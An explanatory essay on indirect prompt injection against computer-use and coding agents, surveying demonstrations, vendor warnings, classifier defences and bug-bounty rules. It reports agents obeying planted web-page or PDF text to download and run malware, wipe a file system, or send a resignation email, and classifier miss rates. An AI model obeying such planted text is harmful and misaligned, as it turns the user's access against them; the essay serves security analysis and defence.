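# Prompt injection in computer-use agents: accepted risk or vulnerability to be fixed?

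## What is a computer-use agent, and how can text on a screen make it run an attacker's code?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer much as a person would. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Often it also issues commands through the command line, a text window for giving instructions directly to the operating system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Computer Use in October 2024 as a public beta, a version released to the public before its maker calls it finished.

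A computer-use agent reads whatever is on the screen, and much of that is written by strangers. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or a file in the hope that an agent will read and follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, a prompt being the input that a model works from. If it succeeds, the agent is hijacked and acts for the attacker, with all the access that the user gave it. In the worst cases, it downloads and runs a program the attacker chose. Vendors warn about this in their documentation. Several have also rejected reports of it, calling it expected behaviour, a known issue, or outside the rules under which they pay for bug reports. Whether those responses are good enough depends a lot on how the agents work.

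### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool* (November 2026 version), describes the cycle in full, with the example of a user who asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop.

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools that the model may call. The current toolset has 17, among them `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `scroll`. Developers typically add a tool for running commands in bash, the usual Linux command line.
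2. The model answers with one or more tool calls. A click is just a name and a pair of coordinates: to open the browser, say, `left_click` at pixel (512, 742).
3. The developer's program carries out each call on the machine and sends back the result. For a screenshot that is an image, for a click a short "OK" will do, and for a command it is whatever the command printed.
4. The model takes in the results. Either it calls more tools, which leads back to step 3, or it answers in plain text and the task ends.

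Steps 3 and 4 repeat without any input from the user, which Anthropic calls the "agent loop". The model only produces text, and the developer's program turns that text into actions. The program can stop and ask a person before a risky step. Anthropic tells developers to put this check before each individual action, because the model can now send several actions in one turn and finish a multistep job before anyone has looked. But a tool call doesn't show whether the action came from the user's request or from instructions on a web page.

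### Where the attacker's text gets in

An attacker can get in at step 3. A screenshot shows everything on display, including adverts and other people's comments, and a command that prints a file returns the file's text, whoever wrote it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper about a public contest in hijacking agents, assumes the attacker controls only a fixed portion of one outside source, such as a single email or page. In its computer-use scenarios, the planted text sits in sidebars, adverts and similar places. An attacker who doesn't own a website might therefore only need to buy an advert on it.

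The model receives all of this in the same input as the user's request. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes how applications join their inputs into "a single stream of text", in which the model cannot tell which section came from which source. This was still true in October 2026. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), text from trusted and untrusted sources becomes one sequence of tokens (the small units, often fragments of words, that a model processes) and passes through the same layers of the network. Screenshots become part of the same input, and Anthropic counts each one as roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.

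Labels in the stream mark the user's message and the results of tool calls, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But this is a learned tendency, and it sometimes fails. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why with the example of a recruiter whose system instructs a model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. A human reader would distinguish the boss's order from an odd sentence in a document, but the model only predicts the next token from a run of text, and developers have to try to add any distinction between "instruction" and "data" on top of that.

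### The ZombAIs demonstration

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried this on Claude Computer Use within days of its release. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* that he aimed to make Claude download and run malware that would connect the machine to a command-and-control server, which attackers use to control computers they have taken over.

Rehberger first used a web page that got Claude to run a command on the first try, but when he tried to get it to download the program from the command line, Claude objected to the untrusted address. He then put up a page that asked the computer, in one ordinary sentence, to download a "Support Tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link in Firefox. It couldn't find the file at first, so it searched for it, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and started it. The machine then connected to Rehberger's server, and he could open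 a session on it.

The page had no instructions about searching or permissions. Claude worked out those steps itself, as it would have for a user with a real support tool, so the attacker didn't need to spell them out. In *ZombAIs*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work", and added that Anthropic had specifically warned of the possibility.

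Rehberger began with a disclaimer that Claude Computer Use was "a Beta Feature" and that his demonstration would show "a fundamental design problem in state-of-the-art LLM-powered Applications and Agents" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of model behind all these products). He also credited Anthropic with being open about the risk. I think a design problem shared by a whole class of products may remain even after the beta is finished.

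In the same week, the security company HiddenLayer published a second test, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024). A planted PDF made the agent delete its machine's entire file system, after Claude had refused a plainer version of the same instruction.

These results come from an early model in a product that was a few days old, so they don't show how often a single sentence on a web page would work against a model from late 2026. Anthropic's newest computer-use toolset no longer needs the beta setting that developers had to switch on for earlier versions. But the same type of attack has worked on later models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on the contest with the planted sidebars and adverts. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts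 against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model, though the success rate differed sharply between models.

### Jailbreaks and coding errors

The term "prompt injection" covers two kinds of attack. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions, usually to get round the vendor's rules for a model, as in a jailbreak. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) traces research on the direct kind to Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and on the indirect kind to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by who mounts the attack. In indirect injection the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. In Rehberger's demonstration, the victim would have been the computer's owner, who had only sent an agent to a web page.

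An injection can also be present without succeeding, a distinction that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* emphasizes. For example, Claude read the planted text but refused to fetch the program from the command line. Some attacks on agents don't involve an injection at all. In August 2026, Willison (2026) corrected his notes on a newer finding by Rehberger after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed instructions from the malicious site. The problem was in the agent's working environment. A count of hijacks should exclude such cases, however bad the result.

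The comparison with ordinary coding errors is more awkward. Take SQL injection, an attack on programs that query a database in the language SQL. A careless program pastes a visitor's input into the middle of a query, and if the input contains SQL, the database runs it. Here too, data has turned into instructions. The same confusion lies behind buffer overflows, where input spills out of the memory set aside for it and can end up running as code. But a database does have separate notions of instruction and data, and the programmer can use them. With what are called parameterised queries, the database can never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. As David C points out, the repair works at the root of the problem, and a prompt has no equivalent separation to restore. (How much follows from that for whether anyone can fix prompt injection is a disputed matter of its own.)

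Conventional flaws are also more predictable. An SQL injection that works today will normally work tomorrow on the same program. A model's output varies from run to run, so the same attack may fail once and then succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the average success rate of five attacks rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25 attempts each.

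David C prefers a different comparison, to a "confused deputy", which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Claude fits the description well. It had permission to click, download and run things, and a web page with none of those permissions led Claude to use them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies to distinguish them from classical ones, which developers can normally fix.

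### The words that security teams use

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker runs a program of their choice on the victim's machine from another computer. CAISI built a test of this for agents. It gave an agent a command line on a stand-in for the user's computer and planted an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who succeeds can run any code on the machine and use that access to carry out a traditional cyberattack.

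A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property the product is supposed to keep. An example is a web form that lets a stranger read the whole customer database. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" makes this definition broad. Anthropic never promised that a web page could not command its agent, and warned that one might, but a user could still reasonably assume that strangers aren't allowed to install software.

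Some vendors narrow the question by publishing a list of security boundaries, the separations they promise to enforce. Microsoft's criteria for Windows, as revised in May 2026, include the web browser. A website must not be able to tamper with the native code and data of the Edge browser's sandbox, the enclosure in which the browser runs, so any way for a page to do so is a bug. An administrator who reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, has crossed no boundary on Microsoft's list, and a component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft names it. Rehberger's page is an odd case by this measure, because the agent that fetched and ran the program was already outside the browser, and the page itself never broke out.

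A mitigation makes an attack rarer or less harmful without ruling it out. For example, Windows shuffles the layout of a program's memory so that attackers can't predict where things are. To mitigate prompt injection in agents, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller automatic checks that scan each screenshot for likely injections and steer the model to confirm that an instruction came from the user.

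Somebody has to accept or remove whatever danger remains after that. An accepted risk is a known weakness that the responsible party decides to live with, as when a firm keeps an old server running until the end of the year because replacing it sooner would cost too much. NIST's glossary entry for *risk response* includes the description "intentional and informed decision" and lists accepting a risk alongside avoiding, mitigating, sharing or transferring it. Under NIST's *Acceptable Risk* entry, what counts as acceptable depends on the organisation's own appetite and tolerance for risk. This standard is simple to apply to the firm with the old server, because the firm both makes the decision and bears any loss. With a computer-use agent, the vendor decides what to ship, but the attacker's program runs on a customer's machine.

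A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reports that meet published rules. A report outside the rules is out of scope and earns nothing. A report of a known issue, which is one the vendor has already listed publicly, usually earns nothing either. Whether a vendor pays for a report does not determine whether it will fix the problem. Microsoft runs bounties for many protective features of Windows even though it does not, by default, patch bypasses of them, and a vendor can also fix a problem that it refuses to pay for.

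A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number. Administrators can scan their machines for that identifier to learn which ones still need the update. The identifier often appears in a security advisory, the notice in which a vendor tells customers what is wrong and what to do about it. Many vendors assign CVEs for their own products. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign one, so a vendor is frequently the first to judge whether its own product has a vulnerability that it would have to admit to.

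Rehberger's test machine ended up where a classic RCE would have left it, with a stranger able to open a session and give it commands. But no program had malfunctioned: Firefox downloaded a file when the agent clicked a link, the command line changed a permission when told to, and Linux ran a program that had permission to run. Nearly two years later, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had made Anthropic's coding agent run attacker code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic considered the behaviour to be working as designed. If every part works as designed and a stranger still gets control of the computer, who has to act: the company that trained the model, the developer who connected it to a command line, or the user who switched it on?

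## What do vendors' warnings and documentation tell users?

Anthropic warned about prompt injection on the day it released computer use, in October 2024. It still warns users, and its central admission has hardly changed, although it has dropped the beta label. Anthropic now does more itself to stop attacks, and in its coding agent, Claude Code, a second model has largely replaced the person who used to approve commands. OpenAI gives similar advice to users of its browser agent, but is blunter about the chances of ever solving the problem.

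### Two years of the computer-use warning

*Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024), published on launch day, 22 October 2024, describes a big red "Caution" box in both the developer documentation and the demo's instructions. In it, Anthropic admitted that Claude would sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions, and suggested keeping Claude away from sensitive data and actions. Anthropic said in a companion post that its own Trust & Safety teams had identified the problem, so the company knew about it before any outsider had tried to attack the released product.

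By 14 September 2025, Anthropic was calling computer use "a beta feature with unique risks" and recommending four precautions:

1. Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a container (a lighter form of isolation), with minimal privileges.
2. Avoid giving the model sensitive data, such as login details.
3. Limit internet access to an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted domains.
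4. Have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, and anything that needs consent, such as accepting cookies, making a payment or agreeing to terms of service.

Anthropic repeated all four precautions nearly word for word in October 2026. It introduces them with "consider taking precautions such as", so they are advice rather than conditions of use.

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic still warned that in "some circumstances" Claude "follows commands found in content", even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. The warning gives no rate, so a developer deciding whether to give the agent access to a customer database can't tell from it whether this happens in one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand.

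The automatic defences have changed more. By September 2025, Anthropic was training the model to resist injections and running classifiers by default. When a classifier flagged a screenshot, it steered the model to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. In the 2026 wording, the classifier steers the model to check whether the instruction "really came from you". The model might still ask the user, or it might decide on its own.

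Developers can ask Anthropic's support team to turn the classifiers off. In both years, Anthropic's example of a good reason to do so is an agent with no human in the loop, so the agents most likely to run without this protection are the ones no one is supervising. Anthropic tells developers to keep up the other precautions even with the classifiers on.

Nearly all of this is written for developers. Someone who uses another company's product built on Claude may never see Anthropic's documentation, so Anthropic asks developers to tell their end users about the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use. Whether those users learn about prompt injection then depends on the developer.

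### The end of the beta label

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, computer use left beta on 19 August 2026, nearly 22 months after launch. This applied to the Claude API, which developers use to call the model from their own programs. Google Cloud offered the new toolset a day later, but the feature was still in beta on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms in late October. On the Claude API, models from the Claude 5.5 generation onwards work only with the non-beta version.

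Anthropic removed the beta label from its warning but kept the mention of risks, changing "Computer use is a beta feature with unique risks" to "Computer use has unique risks". A reader of the earlier sentence could have assumed that the risks came from the product being unfinished and would go away with time.

Support for the human check came more slowly. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic released ready-made code, in beta, for running the agent, with a place for developers to add an approval step. Before then, developers who wanted such a check had to build it themselves.

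Anthropic's marketing gives a different impression from its documentation. *Build production agents with computer use*, which announced the feature's general availability, doesn't mention prompt injection. Its example is an AI agent that reads an insurance intake document, follows the team's filing procedure and completes the submission in an insurer's web portal. Anthropic also announced that customers could use the feature for work covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Davide Locatelli, a research engineer at one customer, reported that the company's agents work inside healthcare and insurance systems and that its longest claims workflow had dropped from 32 minutes to 13.

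In its documentation, Anthropic advises against giving the model login details and tells developers not to use it for "sensitive user information without human oversight". A firm could perhaps satisfy both by having someone oversee each claim, but a manager who read only the announcement wouldn't know to do this.

Anthropic's browser extension changed status in a similar way. The company's *Release Notes* introduced Claude for Chrome in August 2025 as "an experimental browser extension". A year later, *Claude in Chrome opens to everyone* (2026), from the unofficial newsletter This week in Claude, reported that the extension had left its pilot and was available on every paid plan, with a safety classifier screening its autonomous actions.

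### Claude Code and the person who approves

Claude Code works mainly through files and the command line rather than screenshots, but it raises the same problem more directly because it often runs on the programmer's own machine. *Claude Code Security Warning*, a post on a personal website, reproduces the notice that the program shows users. According to the notice, users should always review Claude's responses and, "due to prompt injection risks, only use it with code you trust". The advice about trusted code is hard to follow for a programmer whose project depends on hundreds of packages written by strangers.

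In June 2026, Claude Code still asked users for approval before it edited a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we approach security* told users under the heading "User responsibility": "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." This at least matched how the product worked, since users had proposals to review and approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on three subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it flags as unsafe. By 24 November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, except for organisations with a HIPAA configuration. Users can switch back to manual approval.

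On 24 August the responsibility passage was still in Anthropic's *How we approach security*, on the same page as a description of a classifier that reviews actions "instead of you". Read literally, the passage covers only what a user approves, and in auto mode the user approves very little. It doesn't settle who is responsible when the classifier lets a bad command through. (The contract terms may, but that is a legal question.)

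Anthropic had good reasons for the change. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the "User responsibility" passage, which made users responsible for a check that most people in Anthropic's own study failed to carry out.

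A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, shows little about what auto mode adds, because Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models. By comparison, 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in that company's Codex agent with its own automatic review. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who developed attacks against the current one might do better.

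In a separate, harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode, and the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were built to find failures and that the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate in ordinary use.

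Anthropic relaxed its advice on isolation as its confidence grew. When auto mode was a research preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running it in isolated environments. By 23 September 2026, *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an additional defence. By default, the classifier blocks downloading and executing code, which would cover what Claude did in Rehberger's demonstration. Anthropic still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In the study with paid testers, about one dangerous command in nine got past the classifier, and without isolation such a command would run with whatever access the user has.

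### OpenAI's advice to Atlas users

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode in which a model reads web pages and clicks and types in them for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compares prompt injection to scams and concludes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI also acknowledges that the nature of the attack makes it difficult to guarantee that a given attack can never work.

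Most of the post describes OpenAI's own defenses. OpenAI trained a model to attack the Atlas agent. The model drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the text before committing to a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed, and it had already sent one such update to all Atlas users.

Users, for their part, get three recommendations:

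- Use the agent logged out when the task doesn't need an account, or limit which sites it can sign in to.
- Read confirmation requests carefully before agreeing to a purchase or an email.
- Give specific instructions instead of something like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

OpenAI's own demonstration shows an attack that only part of this advice could have stopped. The automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the CEO. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The request was already narrow and needed access to the mailbox, so neither specific instructions nor logged-out mode would have helped. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, and a user who read that request properly could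 have stopped the resignation. A user who clicks through such requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did would have approved it.

### The statements side by side

| Product | Date | Label | What the vendor admits | What the vendor does | What it asks of users or developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | Oct 2024 | Public beta | Claude sometimes follows commands in content against the user's instructions | Displays a red caution box; supplies a demo that runs in a container | Isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions |
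| Claude computer use | Sept 2025 | Beta | The same | Trains the model to resist; classifiers steer it to ask the user for confirmation | Take four precautions; inform end users and get their consent |
| Claude computer use | Oct–Nov 2026 | No beta label on the Claude API or Google Cloud; beta elsewhere (October) | The same | Trains the model to resist; classifiers steer it to check where an instruction came from | The same, and review actions and logs |
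| Claude Code | June 2026 | None given | No system is completely immune to attack | Asks before edits and most commands | Review code and commands before approval; take responsibility for that review |
| Claude Code | Nov 2026 | None given | Auto mode does not guarantee safety | Classifier reviews actions by default | Review sensitive operations; use virtual machines for scripts, especially with outside web services |
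| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Dec 2025 | None given | Prompt injection will probably never be fully solved | Searches for attacks automatically; retrains the agent; asks for confirmation of some actions | Stay logged out where possible; check confirmations; give narrow instructions |

### Four kinds of statement

Vendors put several different things under the heading of security, and it helps to separate them.

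Some statements disclose a limit, such as Anthropic's sentence about commands in content and OpenAI's remark that the problem may never be solved. They give users a reason for caution, but without an attack success rate or a list of conditions, they are little help in deciding which tasks are safe.

Safety instructions are more practical, though some protect users much more than others. A virtual machine or an allowlist limits the damage even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. Asking for narrower tasks only makes it less likely that the model is fooled. Reading every confirmation request works as long as the user stays alert, but Anthropic's study suggests that users soon stop paying attention.

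The "User responsibility" passage is the clearest transfer of responsibility. Anthropic's request that developers inform end users and obtain consent is a less obvious one because it reads like a safety instruction. Informing someone of a risk doesn't make an attack less likely. It moves the job of warning from Anthropic to the developer, and the consent moves part of the decision to the end user. OpenAI's post has no comparable passage. OpenAI relies on the user to catch a bad confirmation request but doesn't declare the user responsible for missing one.

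Vendors also make claims of protection, such as the 720 failed attacks. These claims can be tested, and vendors sometimes have to revise them. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Code's restriction on writing outside the project folder as "a clear security boundary". By 24 November, it was describing the boundary as "a permission prompt" and explaining that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The revised description mostly discloses a limit, which makes it more useful than the original claim. To enforce the restriction, users have to turn on sandboxing, which restricts commands at the level of the operating system.

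### What a careful user could still do

Suppose a developer at a small insurance firm follows every piece of advice in Anthropic's computer-use documentation from autumn 2026. She sets up a virtual machine with minimal privileges, puts no passwords or customer data on it, and blocks all internet traffic except to a few sites she trusts. A colleague confirms any action with real consequences, and she reviews the logs afterwards.

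Rehberger's attack would mostly fail here. His page wouldn't be on the allowlist, so the agent couldn't open it. If someone posted the same sentence as a comment on a permitted site, the agent might obey, but the download would have to come from a permitted site too. Even if the malware ran, it couldn't reach the attacker's server, and there would be nothing on the machine worth stealing. She could delete the virtual machine and start again. (All this assumes that she applies the allowlist to the whole machine's traffic, and not just to the browser.)

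With this setup she could reasonably have the agent:

- test the firm's own software, using invented customers;
- collect public information, such as published prices, from the permitted sites;
- reorganise copies of files that contain nothing confidential;
- fill in forms with harmless content, if her colleague checks them before submission.

The first two are close to Anthropic's own suggestions of automated software testing and background information gathering "in trusted environments". These jobs are useful, but she couldn't have the agent sort her email, research a question on the open web or book a trip while she is in a meeting, which are the sort of errands people want an agent for. She would have to supervise even ordinary browsing, since accepting cookies is on the list of things a person should confirm.

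She also couldn't build the insurance agent as Anthropic's launch announcement describes it. The agent would need an open session in the insurer's portal and a document full of personal details. The allowlist wouldn't keep an attacker's text out, because a claimant could put it in the document. The closest she could get is an agent that fills in the form and waits for a clerk to read it and press the button. Anthropic's rule about human oversight permits that, but the design would still conflict with its advice to keep sensitive data away from the model.

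## What do bug-bounty rules exclude, and what do they pay for?

Bug-bounty rules that mention jailbreaks usually exclude them, but rules on indirect prompt injection vary much more. OpenAI and Google now pay for some hijacks of their agents, although Google has refused to pay for similar attacks on one of its products. Anthropic's public rules don't mention prompt injection by name. All three companies changed their rules between October 2025 and May 2026, so descriptions from the summer of 2025 are out of date.

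### What 264 vendors' rules contained in August 2025

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, University of Edinburgh researchers Piao, Woods and Li (2025) made the first systematic study of how these rules treat AI. They took 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and looked for each company's rules in the security contact file that many websites carry, on the main bug-bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 documents, some little more than an email address. They sorted every passage about AI by topic and used archived versions to trace changes up to August 2025.

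The study found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, so someone who hijacked one of those companies' agents would have had no official place to report it. Another 40% ran a bounty that paid for valid reports. Only 18% of all the vendors mentioned AI in their rules, though about half of the companies that make the underlying models did.

Prompt injection was in scope in ten policies and out of scope in four. Fourteen policies is a small number, and the study counts prompt injection as a single category, so a vendor that accepted only the indirect kind would be counted the same as one that accepted both. Jailbreaks, which the study counts separately, were in scope in three policies and out of scope in eight.

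Vendors were most willing to accept reports when their rules described what an attacker gains. Nine policies put unauthorised access to data in scope, eight did the same for bypassing limits on what a user may do, and none excluded either. A hijack can be described by its technique ("prompt injection") or by its result ("a stranger can read the customer's files"). Piao and colleagues connect this to a disagreement about whether AI flaws are special. Some argue that a data leak is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL or a language model, so the old rules already cover it. Others argue that AI flaws need their own rules, partly because it is unclear how anyone would "patch" a model.

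The study also counted the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI issues. The counts cover every kind of AI issue, including hallucinations and offensive output:

- Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable security impact.
- Seven described the behaviour as expected.
- Five excluded problems that nobody could reproduce reliably.
- Four considered the risk low. GitHub, for example, accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability.
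- Two argued that they couldn't patch the problem.

If a web page gets an agent to run a stranger's program, it would be hard to call the risk low. But a vendor can still turn down the report for the other three reasons, without disputing that the attack does harm. The model followed written instructions, as it is meant to. The attack may fail on the next attempt, and the vendor may have no patch that removes the weakness altogether.

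Vendors whose rules don't mention AI may still fix prompt injections. The study put 115 vendors in its "silent" group, whose rules had not been updated for AI. One of them, the coding-tool maker Cursor, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

The study found 33 bounty programmes with public prices that applied to AI reports. Twenty used the same scale as for ordinary vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI reports than for most other reports of similar severity, and four paid less. None had a higher top award for AI reports than for ordinary vulnerabilities.

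Microsoft updated its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to refine how it evaluates reports and sets payouts. A separate Microsoft table sets severity levels for common types of AI vulnerability. Such a table lets a vendor accept a report as a vulnerability and still rate it as minor, which a plain exclusion doesn't allow.

### OpenAI's new bounty for hijacks

In 2023, OpenAI excluded the content of prompts and responses from its bug bounty unless a report showed a verifiable security impact. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that problems with a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and that solving them usually takes a lot of research. Researchers could report these problems through another channel, but for no reward.

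Under the exception, someone who showed a web page making an agent run malware could argue that the hijack had a security impact, but could not know beforehand whether OpenAI would agree.

The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March is much clearer. It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time, and the top award is $7,500. The program still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as biological risks.

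OpenAI pays for these hijacks without classing them as ordinary vulnerabilities. It describes the programme as covering issues that "fall outside conventional security vulnerabilities but still pose real risks". The classification affects how much researchers can earn, because OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000 for critical vulnerabilities, according to GReverse's *OpenAI's New Safety Program*, up from $20,000 in 2023. A typical security report earns far less than the maximum, so the difference in pay between the two programmes is probably smaller for an average researcher. OpenAI can also move reports between the programmes, so a hijack that also exposed a coding error in the agent's sandbox might end up in the better-paid one.

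The 50% threshold makes sense for the staff who check reports, because they need to repeat an attack to confirm it and later to test a fix. It also helps researchers, who can measure their own success rate before submitting and get a much clearer reason for rejection than "cannot be reproduced".

The threshold is a poor measure of danger, though. A page that hijacks one visiting agent in ten doesn't qualify, but if a thousand agents visited, it would hijack about a hundred. The threshold also gets harder to reach as models improve. In the Trajectory Labs tests, fewer than 6% of attempts against OpenAI's coding agent succeeded on average. An average that low can include a few highly reliable attacks, but if most of the attacks that still work on newer models succeed only occasionally, the bounty gives researchers little reason to report them.

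OpenAI has another category for agents that do something else potentially harmful. The harm must be plausible and material, but there is no required success rate. The category covers only actions "not listed above", which excludes third-party hijacks because the rules list them earlier. A researcher whose third-party hijack works 30% of the time therefore can't submit it under this category.

### Vulnerabilities and "abuse risks" at Google

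Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI products on 26 October 2023, after making voluntary AI commitments at the White House that July. Google added AI reports to an existing bounty for abuse. It distinguishes abuse from vulnerabilities, and that distinction is directly relevant to prompt injection.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (March 2025 version) distinguish a vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is a feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in unexpected ways. Often the feature should stay, with protections that stop people from exploiting it at scale. Google gives the example of a social app that lets users import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, someone could use this to build a large database of users for spam. The remedy is a quota, which lets ordinary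 users keep the feature.

Prompt injection partly fits this description. An agent has to act on written text to be useful, so Google can't simply remove that ability. Classifiers and confirmation requests would correspond to the quota.

But a hijack is closer to an ordinary vulnerability in the scale needed to do harm. Looking up contacts causes damage only when it's done thousands of times, while a single hijack is enough to put malware on someone's computer. A protection that stops 99% of hijacks does well by an abuse team's standard, but the remaining victims lose just as much as they would have without it.

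Google did pay for some hijacks under the abuse label. The March 2025 rules accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. They also accepted injections into tools whose responses were used to make decisions directly affecting victims. Piao and colleagues report that Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. The first reason doesn't apply to a hijack, which harms someone other than the attacker. Hijacks may well be infeasible to prevent fully too, but Google still paid for some of them.

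Google based its awards on two ratings, impact and probability. An attack that rated high on both could earn up to $13,337. One with high impact but low probability earned $1,337, and one that rated low on both earned only a public credit. To judge probability, Google looked at what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and at how likely the victim was to notice. An unlikely but very damaging attack can't earn anything under a strict cut-off like OpenAI's.

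Google announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The program excludes direct prompt injection and jailbreaks but pays for indirect injection that causes "rogue actions", which are changes to a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek reports that such attacks earn up to $20,000 in flagship products, which include the Gemini apps and AI features in Google Search, and up to $15,000 in standard products, such as the coding agent Jules. An outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The basic maximum of $20,000 for a flagship product is 50% more than the most Google offered under the abuse rules.

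### Antigravity's known issues

About six weeks later, Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with an agent that can browse the web and run commands. Researchers soon began reporting prompt injections, and Google then started listing them publicly as known issues, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that by 25 November 2025 the list included both data theft and code execution. Neither was eligible for a reward, but Google was working on fixes.

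Willison quoted several of the entries in a Hacker News comment. In one, Google admitted that the agent is cautious with commands but "can be influenced to run malicious commands". In another, it said that the agent is also cautious with sensitive files, but that nothing enforces this caution. These entries are more specific than most warnings that vendors give their users.

The contrast with Google's main AI programme is hard to justify by harm. An injection that changed a victim's data in the Gemini app could earn up to $20,000, while one that ran the attacker's commands on a programmer's computer in Antigravity earned nothing, although those commands could also change the programmer's data and much else.

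Google would presumably argue that it pays bounties for information, and that it already had this information. Its March 2025 rules likewise excluded known issues. This works well for ordinary bugs, because once someone has reported one, there is no point in paying others who find it, and a patch soon fixes it.

The Antigravity entries are much broader than that. They cover commands triggered by untrusted content in general, so a researcher who finds a new way to plant the text or get the model to follow it may earn nothing, even if the finding is useful to Google. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes a report that Google rejected on these grounds, even though the known issue Google cited was somewhat different from the one reported.

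The same list included an exception. ndevtk, a website that publishes security findings, quotes its instruction to file a report if the agent's automatic execution policy for the terminal is "Off". Mindgard, a security company, explains that in this setting Antigravity automatically runs only commands the user has put on an allowlist. By default, the model decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking.

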